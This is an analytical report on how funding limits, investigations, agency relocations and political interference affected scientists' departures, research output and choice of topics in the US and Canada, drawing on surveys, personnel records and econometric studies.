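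Most of the departures that the union publicised followed job cuts. Kenneth Lee, the fisheries department's leading expert on oil spills, received notice in May 2012 that his job was at risk and left to run ocean research at Australia's national science agency. Jean-Pierre Gagnon, an engineer who specialised in rail tank car safety, received a similar notice that spring and retired in March 2013. Four months later, a train of the tank cars he had been reviewing derailed and exploded in the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic, killing 47 people, though nothing suggests that he could have prevented it.

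The clearest resignation on principle was that of Munir Sheikh, the head of Statistics Canada. In 2010 the government replaced the compulsory long census form with a voluntary survey, and the responsible minister, Tony Clement, gave the impression that Statistics Canada supported the change. Sheikh could not publicly contradict a minister while he held the post. He resigned and said in his statement that a voluntary survey could not replace a compulsory census.

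## How stem cell limits and the China Initiative affected where scientists worked, 2001–2024

Nobody compared Canada's restricted scientists with similar scientists who could speak freely, but researchers have made that kind of comparison for two US policies. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, and in 2018 the Justice Department began a programme that investigated academics with ties to China. Neither policy was political subordination of safety research, because neither was a response to unwelcome findings. Bush objected to destroying embryos, and the Justice Department was looking for hidden links to China. But both policies made some scientists' work harder or riskier while leaving similar colleagues alone, so the policies' effects are easier to identify.

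### Bush's limit on stem cell funding

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson, a biologist at the University of Wisconsin, was the first to isolate human ones, in 1998. The cells that descend from one embryo make up a cell line, and starting a new line normally meant destroying the embryo. A biotechnology company paid for Thomson's work because Congress had barred federal funding for research that destroyed embryos. The ban was another amendment by Jay Dickey, the congressman behind the restriction on gun research.

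In August 2000 the NIH decided that it could still fund research on stem cell lines that other people had created with private money. In April 2001 the new administration stopped the NIH days before it was due to review the first applications (Levine 2006, *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*). On 9 August, Bush announced that federal money could pay only for research on lines that already existed, and said that more than sixty would qualify. Five years later there were only 21, all grown on mouse cells, an outdated technique that made it harder to turn discoveries into treatments.

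Scientists could still use newer lines if a state or a private donor paid. If they also had federal grants for the approved lines, they had to run two physically separate laboratories. President Obama lifted the limit in March 2009.

### Job offers and plans to move

Newspapers predicted that stem cell scientists would leave the United States. The best-known scientist to leave was Roger Pedersen, who moved from San Francisco to Britain in 2001. He made that decision before Bush announced the limit, and cited the political uncertainty around his work.

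Levine, then a doctoral student at Princeton, tried to find out how typical Pedersen was. In autumn 2005 he surveyed US stem cell scientists at universities and non-profit institutes and got 365 usable responses. A few months later he put similar questions to biochemists and physiologists who did not use stem cells, and 1,029 answered. Among laboratory heads, 34% of the stem cell scientists thought they would probably leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21% of the others.

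The stem cell scientists also had more chances to leave. Levine's *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006) reported on the job offers both groups had received in the previous year, and California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes the main results. Heads of stem cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as other laboratory heads to have had an offer, and 5.3 times as likely to have had one from abroad. California accounted for 34% of offers to stem cell scientists and 11% of offers to the others.

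Job offers reflect employers' demand as well as scientists' interest in moving. California's voters had approved $3 billion for stem cell research in November 2004, and its universities were openly recruiting. Stem cell research was also fashionable, so its leaders would probably have had more offers than physiologists whoever was president. The foreign offers are harder to interpret because 35% of the stem cell laboratory heads were born outside the United States, compared with 20% of the others, and those born abroad may have had better contacts there.

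The replies about plans to leave are more informative, because Levine could compare states. Some states restricted stem cell research by law and a few actively supported it, while the federal limit applied everywhere. He asked laboratory heads to rate their chance of leaving from one to ten, and adjusted for age, tenure and birthplace. Working in a restrictive state raised the rating by 1.1 points more for stem cell scientists than for other biomedical researchers. Outside the restrictive states, stem cell scientists were not clearly more likely than the other researchers to plan a move. The federal limit alone therefore seems to have led few of them to consider moving, perhaps because it restricted only funding, while some state laws restricted the research itself.

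Policy was also only one reason to move. When Levine asked laboratory heads for the single most important factor in a decision about moving, 37% chose the strength of the collaborator network at the new place and 15% chose state funding for stem cells. *State stem cell policy and the geographic preferences of scientists* (Levine, 2012) later confirmed that permissive laws strongly predicted which states stem cell scientists preferred. But his surveys covered preferences and offers, and did not follow scientists to see who left.

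### American papers fell behind, then caught up

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured output instead. They started with 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells that an NIH report had treated as important. For each year, they counted the later papers that cited these 16, separating those by US-based authors from those by authors elsewhere.

A falling American share of stem cell papers would not by itself have shown that the limits were responsible, because other countries were catching up in many sciences. For comparison, the economists made the same count for 51 core papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American laboratories had also made the breakthrough in that field in 1998, but the government had placed no special limits on it. Suppose Americans and foreigners published equal numbers of papers in each field before 2001. Afterwards,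 each group publishes 200 papers a year on RNA interference, but on stem cells the Americans publish 120 and the foreigners 200. The American shortfall on stem cells is then 40%, and the general spread of science to other countries cannot explain it.

The real shortfall averaged about that size, but it shrank over time. American stem cell output was about 59% below the expected level in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below it from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

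Researchers at leading universities and Americans who worked with foreign partners led the recovery. Researchers at the 25 leading American universities had almost caught up from 2004, while those at other institutions recovered only in part. Leading universities could raise private money. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors two years later. The first state grants went out in December 2005, too late to start the rebound. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign partners fell behind in 2001 but not afterwards, whereas papers with only American authors fell much further. An American scientist with a foreign collaborator could stay in the field without moving abroad.

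The timing raises doubt about whether the limit caused the fall in American output. Output was already 51% below the expected level in 2001, but papers published that year mostly came from work begun before Bush's August speech. Furman and colleagues attribute the early fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election, and accept that uncertainty may have discouraged researchers more than the limit itself did.

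The result also depends on the comparison field. Compared with research on adult and animal stem cells instead of RNA interference, American work on human embryonic stem cells lagged clearly only in 2002 and 2003. The researchers distrust this comparison because scientists could switch between the two kinds of stem cell research. But switching would have raised American output on adult and animal cells and made the gap look larger. It is more likely that the gap was short-lived because the limit also hurt related research in the same laboratories, or because something else was slowing American stem cell science as a whole.

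### The China Initiative

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to stop China from stealing American technology and trade secrets. The Justice Department included universities among its targets. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the department openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and criminally charged two dozen. Most academic cases were about paperwork, such as failing to mention a Chinese position or grant when applying for federal money.

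The NIH began its own inquiries in 2018, the year the China Initiative started. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that by July 2021 these inquiries had reached at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and that about 90% of the cases involved China. Some scientists lost their grants or their jobs.

The government had a legitimate interest in knowing who else was paying the scientists it funded, but *The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022), an editorial by the editor of the *Science* journals, argued that the investigators had found little or no evidence of stolen trade secrets. In the best-known case, federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later. The Justice Department formally ended the programme on 23 February 2022, though *When the geopolitical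 threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* notes that a broader strategy against threats from several countries replaced it. In 2024 the NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers, according to the column *Pandora's Box*.

### Fear and departures

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more, usually because they feared legal liability for a mistake on a form.

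These shares are probably too high. A group founded in response to Chen's arrest sponsored the survey, frightened people had more reason to answer it, and Xie and colleagues warn that the likely biases exaggerate the harm. Some of the fear also came from outside the government. When respondents explained why they felt unsafe, 67% chose federal investigations and 65% chose anti-Asian hate and violence, which had become more common during the pandemic. Even so, 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

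Junior faculty were more likely to consider moving abroad, while senior faculty were more likely to avoid federal grants. Junior researchers have less to leave behind, and senior researchers with established laboratories can sometimes manage without another grant.

A 2023 *PNAS* article by Xie and colleagues counted departures using the affiliations on more than 200 million papers. It identified scientists with Chinese surnames who first published from the United States and later from another country. *Reverse Brain Drain*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies China's economy, reports that about 900 such scientists left in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, and that departures rose by 75% after the China Initiative began. The share of departing scientists who went to mainland China or Hong Kong grew from 48% to 67%.

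Departures were rising long before 2018, so the Initiative cannot have caused the whole 75% increase. If that figure compares 2021 with 2018, about 1,500 scientists left in 2018, and departures had been growing by roughly 7% a year since 2010. At that rate, about 1,800 would have left in 2021. The excess would be around 800 people, a little under a third of that year's departures.

Even the 800 may have had other reasons for leaving. Chinese universities were offering money and prestige, and the pandemic disrupted people's plans. The count includes doctoral students who published a paper or two in the United States and then went home, as many had always intended. The earlier version of the study, which counted only returns to China and used far fewer papers, showed a smaller acceleration in returns after 2018. Among junior life scientists, the rate of return slowed. Xie and colleagues also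 point out that the number returning to China is very small compared with the number of Chinese-American scientists who stay.

*Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists*, another of Levine's papers, found that China's appeal to US biomedical scientists was largely limited to the Chinese diaspora. American scientists without family or language ties to China had less reason to move there after losing Chinese collaborators, so emigration is a poor measure of the harm to them.

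### Changing the subject instead of the job

Two studies have compared US scientists who had Chinese co-authors with US scientists whose foreign co-authors were all from other countries. Both groups were used to working across borders, but the investigations mainly threatened those with Chinese co-authors.

Jia and colleagues examined 35,140 life scientists who had coauthored papers with scientists in China between 2010 and 2014 and 78,086 whose foreign coauthors were all in other countries. After 2018, the scientists with Chinese ties published about 2% fewer biomedical papers than expected from the trend in the other group, and citations to those papers fell by about 10%. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic. Jia and colleagues also found signs that these scientists had become more likely to leave the United States, but call this evidence only suggestive. In interviews, several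 scientists said they were avoiding new projects with China, which had forced them onto other topics and made them somewhat less productive.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, studied these changes of topic directly. Their exposed group was 6,926 scientists in many fields who had published at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013. They matched them to 13,685 others with similar fields, career stages, funding and publication records.

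The study measured changes of topic by comparing the journals a scientist cited in each new paper with those the same scientist had cited over an earlier five-year period. The score is zero if the mix of journals is identical and one if there is no overlap. A semiconductor physicist who begins citing journals on fluid flow, which is roughly the change Chen made after his arrest, would get a high score.

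Before 2019 the two groups had nearly the same average score, about 0.51. Afterwards the average rose in both groups, by about 0.01 more among scientists with Chinese ties. This difference is small but statistically significant, and it could reflect a small change in everyone's score or a large change in a few people's scores.

By the end of 2021, 8% of the exposed scientists had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the matched group. Li and colleagues counted someone as having left science only after three years without a paper. In a group of 6,926, the 3-point gap is about 200 people, many of whom may have retired or moved to a company that doesn't publish. This figure excludes scientists who emigrated and kept publishing, so it and the count of emigrants measure largely different losses.

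Federal funding fell too, by 17.5% relative to the matched group. That percentage depends heavily on how the analysis treats years when a scientist had no grant, and the number of federal grants fell by only a few percent. The more scientists changed topic, the less funding they lost on average. But scientists chose whether to change, and those with the resources to start something new may have been better at winning grants anyway.

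Instead of leaving, a scientist can change topic, which lets her escape the risk and keep her job. Suppose that staying on a dangerous topic would do a researcher an expected harm of 50, through lost grants and legal trouble, while changing topic would do 20 and moving abroad 80. She changes topic. If the government becomes harsher and the expected harm of staying on the topic rises to 100, she still changes topic, because that is still the least harmful option. Departures can therefore stay flat while interference gets much worse. The university still employs her but has lost her work on the original problem, much as Soviet biology lost Dubinin's genetics when he took up studying birds.

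Changing topic protects a scientist only if the danger comes from the topic. If investigators suspect her because of her ancestry, they may still suspect her when she works on something else. Li and colleagues' results fit that explanation. Changing topic gave scientists of Asian descent and junior scientists no detectable protection against losing funding. In sensitive fields such as nanotechnology, the scientists who changed topic most lost more funding. Of the exposed scientists who stopped publishing, 64% were of Asian descent, compared with 56% of the exposed group as a whole.

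### Academic freedom and patents in 157 countries

Both American policies were narrow, and scientists could find ways around them. *Academic Freedom and Innovation* (Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) examines changes in academic freedom across whole countries. It compares patent applications in 157 countries between 1900 and 2015 with an index of academic freedom from the University of Gothenburg. The index combines expert judgements on questions such as whether scholars can choose and publish their research and whether universities run their own affairs.

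The estimates account for permanent differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year. When academic freedom rose by one standard deviation, a country filed 41% more patent applications two years later. Each patent also received 29% more citations. A standard deviation is a big change, roughly a third of the distance between the least and most free countries in the data.

Academic freedom and patents might rise together for some other reason. A government that opens its universities may also open its markets, or a country may grant scholars more freedom because its industries are already thriving. The economists tried to address this with instrumental variables, a method that requires a factor that affects patents only through its effect on academic freedom. They use this factor to predict each country's academic freedom, then test whether higher predicted freedom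 goes with more patents. A lottery that gave some countries freer universities would be ideal, because its results would be random and could affect patents only through academic freedom.

Audretsch and colleagues had no random assignment to rely on, so they used a country's levels of democracy and academic freedom five years earlier and its record on both over ten years. Their estimates ranged from 37% to 61% more patent applications.

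These instruments predict academic freedom well, but they probably affect patents in other ways too. Democracies tend to have more independent courts and more secure property rights, both of which encourage companies to invent. Past academic freedom may reflect the same wealth or stable government that produces patents today. Testing how well an instrument predicts academic freedom can't rule out these other effects. The direction of the result is believable, but the 41% figure is too uncertain to use as a forecast.

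Patents are also an indirect sign of where talented people go. A country may file more of them because foreign scientists arrive, because fewer of its own leave, or because the scientists it already has become more productive. Companies also file many patents without help from universities. Unlike the study of German émigré chemists, a national total does not show who moved or what they worked on. Patents are a particularly poor measure of safety research, since a scientist who finds that a solvent causes cancer usually has nothing to patent.

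### How far the results apply to suppressed findings

| Study | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Levine | Heads of stem cell laboratories and of other biomedical laboratories | 34% against 21% expected to leave their institution |
| Furman and colleagues | US and foreign stem cell papers, relative to RNA interference | US output 59% lower in 2002–03, 29% lower in 2004–07 |
| SCCEI | Departures of scientists with Chinese surnames, before and after 2018 | Up 75%, on a trend that was already rising |
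| Jia and colleagues | Life scientists with Chinese co-authors and with other foreign co-authors | 2% fewer biomedical papers, about 10% fewer citations |
| Li and colleagues | Scientists with Chinese co-authors and matched scientists without | 8% against 5% stopped publishing |
| Audretsch and colleagues | Countries as their academic freedom changed | 41% more patent applications per standard deviation |

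The percentages measure different things, so they are only roughly comparable, but research on a restricted subject fell much more than the number of working scientists did. Far more scientists talked about leaving than left. This is a reason for caution about the 2025 surveys, in which large shares of American scientists said they were considering leaving.

Scientists whose safety findings are suppressed will probably also change topic or funder before they change country. Suppression usually targets the subject of the research rather than the researcher, so a toxicologist who stops studying the contested chemical is likely to be safe. That would make changing topic more attractive than it was for the Chinese-American scientists, and staff counts would show less of the damage.

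But most of the scientists in these studies worked at universities, where they could choose their next project. Government scientists often need a manager's approval to change topic. They can also leave their jobs without emigrating, since a university or company in the same city may hire them. Both differences make resignation more likely than the 3-point gap in Li and colleagues' study suggests, at least for people with good outside offers.

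The recovery in stem cell research is the result least likely to carry over to safety research. Donors gave Harvard millions because they hoped for cures, and several foreign governments wanted to lead the field. Research that might show a profitable product to be dangerous attracts fewer funders, and Garen Wintemute had to pay for some of his gun research himself. Foreign colleagues are also less help when the evidence is in confidential records that only a national regulator can demand from a company.

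Bush's limit was also public and precise, so biologists could look up which cell lines qualified and plan their work accordingly. Officials who suppress a finding seldom publish a rule, so other scientists have to guess what will get them into trouble, as gun researchers did after 1996, and some will give up work that nobody would have stopped.

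## Departures from US science agencies, 2017–2024

US government scientists had new reasons to fear interference during Donald Trump's first term, from January 2017 to January 2021. They are much better documented than the nuclear researchers of the 1970s, because several groups counted them, surveyed them or studied their personnel records. In the surveys, scientists reported that they were demoralised and losing colleagues, but the personnel records show that most career officials stay in their jobs whoever is president.

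### A pesticide and a report on rising seas

Chlorpyrifos is an insecticide that farmers have used on crops such as apples and soybeans. It disables an enzyme that both insect and human nerves need. Researchers at Columbia University who followed children in New York found that those with higher exposure before birth had, on average, poorer working memory at age seven. In November 2016, scientists at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that people were getting more chlorpyrifos from food and water than was safe. The agency had already proposed to end the insecticide's use on food crops. In March 2017 Scott Pruitt, Trump's first head of the agency, refused to do so, saying that the science was unresolved.

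Pruitt's doubts had some basis. In 2016, many members of an outside scientific panel had told the agency not to set a safe limit from measurements of umbilical cord blood in a single study, and the staff had then changed their method. But the law also gave him a reason to dispute the finding, because it allows pesticide residues on food only if there is a reasonable certainty of no harm, however much a ban would cost farmers. He therefore could not accept the assessment and keep the pesticide anyway, so the case was not a policy override. It is not clear subordination either, because he did not hide the assessment, although he would probably not have demanded more certainty from a study that had cleared the chemical. The agency ended the food uses in 2021 after losing in court, and another court overturned that ban in 2023.

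Maria Caffrey, a climate scientist working under contract for the National Park Service, led a study of the risks that rising seas posed to coastal parks. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, officials repeatedly delayed her report and removed every reference to human causes of climate change. She objected, journalists covered the delay, and members of Congress called for an investigation. In May 2018 the service published the report with the references restored.

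The service later told Caffrey that it had no money to renew her contract, although it had promised to rehire her and her branch had a surplus. When she asked her supervisor whether climate change was the reason, he said he did not want to answer. Altering the report was political subordination, even though officials backed down and the report was released, and ending her contract looks like punishment. In the battery dispute of 1953, by contrast, Allen Astin kept his job but failed to get his circular released.

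### Two research offices leave Washington

In August 2018 the agriculture secretary, Sonny Perdue, announced that he would move the Economic Research Service (ERS) and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA) out of Washington. Most ERS staff are economists, who study subjects from farm trade to food safety. NIFA awards about $2 billion a year for research and education. Only some of this work is safety research, but the move is the best-documented case of a government relocating researchers against their wishes.

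Perdue said he wanted to attract and keep staff with training in agriculture, put the offices closer to the people they served, and save money on rent and wages. The department later claimed savings of more than $300 million over 15 years. In June 2019 he chose the Kansas City region, and staff had until 30 September to move or leave.

Some economists at the Economic Research Service (ERS) believed Agriculture Secretary Sonny Perdue was relocating the office in retaliation for their research. In 2018 they had published analyses showing that Trump's tax plan would mainly benefit the richest farm households. Six resigned on the same day in April 2019, and the Brennan Center reports that they alleged continuing retaliation. The White House had also asked Congress to cut the office's staff by more than half. In an August 2019 speech, Mick Mulvaney, Trump's acting chief of staff, called the relocation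 a wonderful way to shrink the government, because federal workers were so hard to fire and these employees were quitting.

Mulvaney's remark is good evidence that the White House welcomed the resignations, but it does not show that the tax research prompted the move. The administration had been looking for agencies to move out of Washington since 2017. NIFA had to move too, and it mostly awards grants rather than publishing politically awkward findings. Perdue may have wanted fewer federal researchers of any kind. Even if he was retaliating, the economists had measured who gained from a tax law, which is not safety research.

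### Half the staff or three-quarters

Of the 181 ERS employees who had to choose whether to move, 141 declined. *The Federal Brain Drain* (Carter, MacKinney and Goldman, 2021) put the loss across both offices at 75% of employees. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, described it as "over half" in *Agency Relocations* (2022). The figures below come from the GAO report's tables and cover permanent full-time staff at the end of September each year.

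| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERS staff | 273 | 210 | 193 | 246 |
| of whom there for two years or less | 44 | 33 | 105 | 163 |
| NIFA staff | 288 | 197 | 183 | 246 |
| of whom there for two years or less | 52 | 32 | 127 | 195 |

Staffing fell lower than the table shows, because many people left just after the September 2019 count. By October, ERS had 164 permanent employees and NIFA had 112, according to KSTP's *USDA relocations curtail ag research, farmer confidence*. Their combined total was 57% lower than three years earlier.

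The higher figure is about right over a longer period. The two offices had 561 staff in September 2018. Three years later, only 134 of their employees had been there for more than two years, so at least 427 of the original 561, or 76%, had left. (GAO's estimates of yearly departures add up to only about 380, but it had trouble dating transfers within the department.) About 10% of staff had left in the year to September 2018, and at that rate roughly 160 of the 561 would have left within three years even without the relocation. The relocation therefore probably caused about 270 of these departures, a little under half of the original staff.

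Before the move, ERS employees estimated that up to 75% might leave, according to Agri-Pulse, a farming news service. The department did not survey them, and its economic analysis assumed that nobody would leave. GAO's *Evidence-Based Policy Making* (2022) concluded that, because of weaknesses in the analysis, the move may not have been the best way to achieve the department's aims. The department objected that an executive agency did not have to follow GAO's methods.

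The relocation gave staff different reasons to leave than suppression of research does. An economist's decision could depend more on ties to Washington, such as a spouse's job, than on how much she valued independence. The biggest measured change in who worked at the offices was racial. The share of Black employees fell from 47% to 19% at NIFA and from 22% to 9% at ERS.

ERS also planned to keep 76 of its 329 posts in Washington. If people in those posts also resigned in unusual numbers, fear of interference would be a more likely explanation than the trouble of moving. GAO's count of departures does not separate them from staff whose posts were to move.

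### What the offices produced afterwards

ERS published fewer research reports and journal articles in fiscal years 2019 and 2020. The number of articles fell by more than half, according to a summary of the audit, *Moving USDA research units from D.C. to K.C. made them less productive* (2023). ERS still produced the usual number of short-term farm market forecasts, because the law requires them and managers gave them priority over other research. Carter and colleagues report delays to dozens of studies, including studies of hunger among veterans and the opioid epidemic in rural areas. An agency that loses staff may therefore keep doing its required work but stop looking for new problems.

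At NIFA, the median time to process a competitive grant rose from 205 days to 235. The agency also lost seven of its eight budget staff. By the end of March 2020, it had made no payments on that year's formula grants to universities. In the three previous years, between a third and nearly all formula grants had received a payment by that point. NIFA caught up by the end of May.

Both offices recovered faster than their critics expected. By September 2021 ERS had 168 economists, three more than before the move, and was publishing about as many research reports as it had in the years before the move. NIFA was processing grants faster than at any time in the previous five years. By June 2022 ERS had 285 permanent staff and NIFA had 323, both more than in 2018.

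The recovery depended partly on relaxing the original plan. Federal News Network's *USDA has recovered from attrition, but new research staff is less diverse* quotes a GAO official who credited faster hiring procedures, telework and permission to hire some people outside Kansas City. Between August 2021 and May 2022, NIFA filled 71 posts with permanently remote staff. The pandemic had made remote work normal, so an agency that moved at another time might have recovered more slowly.

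Counts of reports and grants also don't measure their quality. In September 2021, two-thirds of ERS staff and nearly four-fifths of NIFA staff had been there for two years or less. A research report can take two years, so some reports published in 2021 probably drew on work by people who had left. Gailmard and Patty's model of bureaucratic expertise implies that the newcomers would also have less reason to master the job if they expected another secretary to move their agency, but nobody has tested this at either agency.

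### Counting scientists across the government

About 1,600 scientists left the federal government in the first two years of Trump's presidency, according to a Washington Post analysis of personnel data cited in Vartan and Morber's *Meet the former government officials who quit or retired*. The Post described this as a 1.5% drop, compared with an 8% rise over the same period under Barack Obama, so the figure is a net loss. Total departures must have been far higher, since thousands of federal scientists retire or change jobs in any two years. The 1.5% drop is small, and the halt in growth is more striking.

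Carter and colleagues requested personnel records from individual agencies and found that the losses were uneven. The EPA had over 670 fewer scientists in 2020 than in 2016, a fall of 6%. Over the same period the National Science Foundation, which mainly funds university research, gained nearly 10%, and NASA also grew. General dissatisfaction with federal pay is therefore an unlikely cause. The EPA's losses could still reflect interference, cuts or both, because the administration had wanted a smaller EPA from the start.

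Their definition of a scientist is also broad enough to include inspectors and policy staff. For example, it covers the more than 550 environmental protection specialists the EPA lost, whose duties include enforcing the law. The loss of 185 scientists from the agency's research office, over 12% of its total, is more relevant to safety research.

The number of EPA scientists at one junior grade fell by 35%, compared with 3% to 5% at the two senior grades the study reports. A hiring freeze would produce this pattern, because an agency that keeps promoting people without recruiting runs short of juniors first. The pattern is also compatible with a finding, cited by Vartan and Morber, that long-serving staff made up a disproportionate share of those leaving the EPA, because the agency could fill senior vacancies by promotion and leave the junior posts empty.

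Personnel records rarely show why people leave, so Vartan and Morber asked people who had left. Their list of 31 people who left or lost their posts includes eight whose departures they link to the move to Kansas City. One of them, the soil scientist Nancy Cavallaro, retired five months short of 20 years' service and gave up part of her pension. Jeff Alson, an engineer, left the EPA in 2018 after 40 years. A joint study in 2016 had found that new fuel efficiency standards would save Americans about $100 billion, but by then the federal highway safety agency was projecting that the same standards would cost them over $200 billion. Both agencies defended the analysis behind the rules that followed.

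Brian Etherton, a meteorologist, resigned from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration in 2017 because he expected the government to cut its budget. Congress prevented most of the cuts, and his old division's budget grew. He now sells forecasts to a few commodity traders, who pay for them because nobody else can see them. His case shows that the prospect of interference or cuts can be enough to make someone leave, and that a scientist may accept less openness in the next job. But the two journalists who reported his case found their subjects through news stories and tips, so their list can't be used to estimate how common any motive was.

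### Surveys with few replies

The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had challenged the nuclear regulators in the 1970s, has surveyed federal scientists since the 2000s. It also lobbies for a law on scientific integrity, and it counted 206 "attacks on science" in Trump's four years and 19 in Obama's eight. Jacob Carter, who worked on the surveys discussed here, had been a research fellow at the EPA until January 2017 and left believing that his work had no future there. This background may have affected who chose to reply, though it does not make the answers false.

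Iowa State University ran the 2018 survey for the Union and emailed 63,248 people at 16 agencies. Goldman, Carter and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration*, report 4,211 replies, a response rate of 6.67%. They warn that the results do not represent federal scientists in general. Officials at some agencies had told staff not to take part, and other staff may have feared retaliation or suspected the email was phishing.

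Differences between agencies are more informative than the totals, because the Union's reputation should have influenced replies at every agency. At the EPA, 83% of respondents said that political interests hindered science-based decisions, compared with 32% at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where several respondents praised Trump's appointee, Scott Gottlieb. The share of respondents who feared retaliation for raising concerns rose at the EPA from 24% in 2015 to 44% in 2018. At the FDA it was 22% in 2018, down from 36% in 2006. Scientists were evidently judging their own agency's leaders as well as the president.

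In the same survey, 31% of EPA respondents said they had avoided working on climate change or using the phrase, though nobody had told them to. The figure was 26% at the Interior Department's agencies, 16% at NOAA and 5% at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where few people work on climate.

The Union of Concerned Scientists repeated the survey in autumn 2022, under Joe Biden. Its 2023 report, *Getting Science Back on Track*, records 1,828 replies from the 46,616 people surveyed at six agencies, a response rate of 3.92%. Morale had risen sharply. The share of EPA respondents who thought their office was becoming more effective rose from 5% in 2018 to 51% in 2022. But scientists reported about as much censorship as before. The table shows the share who said they had been asked or told to omit politically contentious words from their scientific work.

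| | CDC | EPA | FDA | Fish and Wildlife Service | NOAA | Agriculture Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 30% | 37% | 14% | 29% | 16% | 23% |
| 2022 | 36% | 31% | 25% | 25% | 21% | 15% |

Scientists may have felt better because they agreed with the new government, or because they minded edits less once their leaders supported the agency's work. Either way, changes in morale are a poor guide to changes in censorship. Answers to a question about a specific request should depend less on what respondents think of the president than answers to a question about morale do.

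With so few replies, the true rates could be very different. In 2022, 456 people reported being asked to omit words. If nobody who ignored the survey had received such a request, the rate among everyone invited would be 1%, compared with 26% among respondents. The same calculation for Canada's 2013 survey gives a minimum of about 6%, counting requests from anyone inside or outside the government to alter or omit findings. The American surveys are good evidence that interference happened at particular agencies, but not of how often it happened.

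### Do officials leave when the other party wins?

Personnel records cover nearly everyone, so they avoid low response rates. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, used the records of 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011, a period with four changes of president. They examined whether career officials left at higher rates after elections, particularly in agencies whose views differed from the new president's.

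The civil service was largely stable, but senior career officials left more often in agencies at odds with the president. In an administration's first three years, political factors raised turnover among senior officials by an estimated 30.9% in some agencies. Senior vacancies may have persuaded some lower-ranking executives to stay and wait for promotion, which would partly hide the effect in an agency's total turnover.

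*Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) matched individuals' personnel records from 1997 to 2019 to voter registrations to identify which civil servants were Democrats and which were Republicans. Political appointees tended to leave under presidents of the other party, but the economists found no such cycle among civil servants, many of whom kept working for presidents they had probably voted against.

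The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to, because an average for the whole civil service can hide a change among a few senior people. Suppose 100,000 civil servants include 1,000 senior officials in agencies the president dislikes, and 8% of each group leaves in a normal year. A 30.9% increase among the senior officials raises their departures from 80 to about 105, but total departures rise only from 8,000 to 8,025, or 0.3%. Bolton and colleagues also measured disagreement with the president by agency, whereas Spenkuch and colleagues measured it by person. If everyone at the EPA disliked a new administrator's treatment of its research, Republicans there might leave as well as Democrats, and a comparison by party would not show the effect.

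Political disagreement can also affect the work of those who stay. Spenkuch and colleagues also studied procurement officers, who manage government contracts, and found that contracts overran their budgets by more when the officer and the president were from different parties. The difference was about 8% of the average overrun. They compared each officer's contracts under presidents of both parties, so permanent differences in ability between officers would not explain the result. A general change in contracting would not explain it either, because a change of president brings some officers into agreement with the White House and puts others out of agreement at the same time. The economists think lower morale is the most likely reason.

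Mark Richardson found that executives in politicized agencies build less expertise and are more likely to leave, which fits the result on performance better than the result on departures. But he measured intentions to leave rather than actual departures, and he asked about politicization, which is different from belonging to a different party than the president. An appointee may rewrite a toxicologist's report even if both are Republicans, and a Democrat at a statistics office may work for a Republican president without any interference.

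None of the three studies examined scientists separately or measured interference with findings. They suggest that a general exodus after an unwelcome election is unlikely, but that departures from a few contested offices, such as the EPA's research arm, are quite plausible. They also suggest that some of the damage comes from people who stay and put in less effort. Unlike a cost overrun, which appears in the accounts, an EPA chemist's decision to stop pursuing an odd result leaves no such record.

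### Integrity policies after 2021

Most federal science agencies adopted scientific integrity policies in or after 2011. These policies vary, but they may protect a scientist's right to publish in journals, discuss her work in public, or check official statements that rely on it. In January 2021 Biden ordered every agency to appoint a scientific integrity officer. He also set up a task force to review past problems, and in 2023 the White House published a framework to help agencies strengthen their policies.

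Scientists who responded to the Union of Concerned Scientists' 2022 survey gave mostly favorable answers. At the Fish and Wildlife Service, the share who said they had received adequate training on the agency's scientific integrity policy rose from 32% in 2015 to 72%. But 71% of all respondents still needed permission to speak to journalists. At the CDC, which had to advise the public on COVID-19 while the White House wanted a return to normal life, 27% said that political pressure had improperly influenced pandemic policy at least half the time.

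The earlier surveys suggest a more basic weakness in integrity policies. At the Fish and Wildlife Service, the share of respondents who said the agency followed its policy rose from 50% to 63% between 2015 and 2018, but the share who feared retaliation also rose, from 29% to 36%. Goldman and colleagues suggest that the policies mainly covered scientists and other career staff, while the complaints were often about political appointees. An integrity officer could object when someone deleted mentions of climate change from Caffrey's report, but it would have been much harder to use an integrity policy to stop a cabinet secretary from moving an office to another city.

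A later president could also easily reverse the new protections by withdrawing Biden's order, because Congress had not passed the Scientific Integrity Act, which would have written the principles into law. Several scientists told the Union in 2022 that they feared such a reversal.

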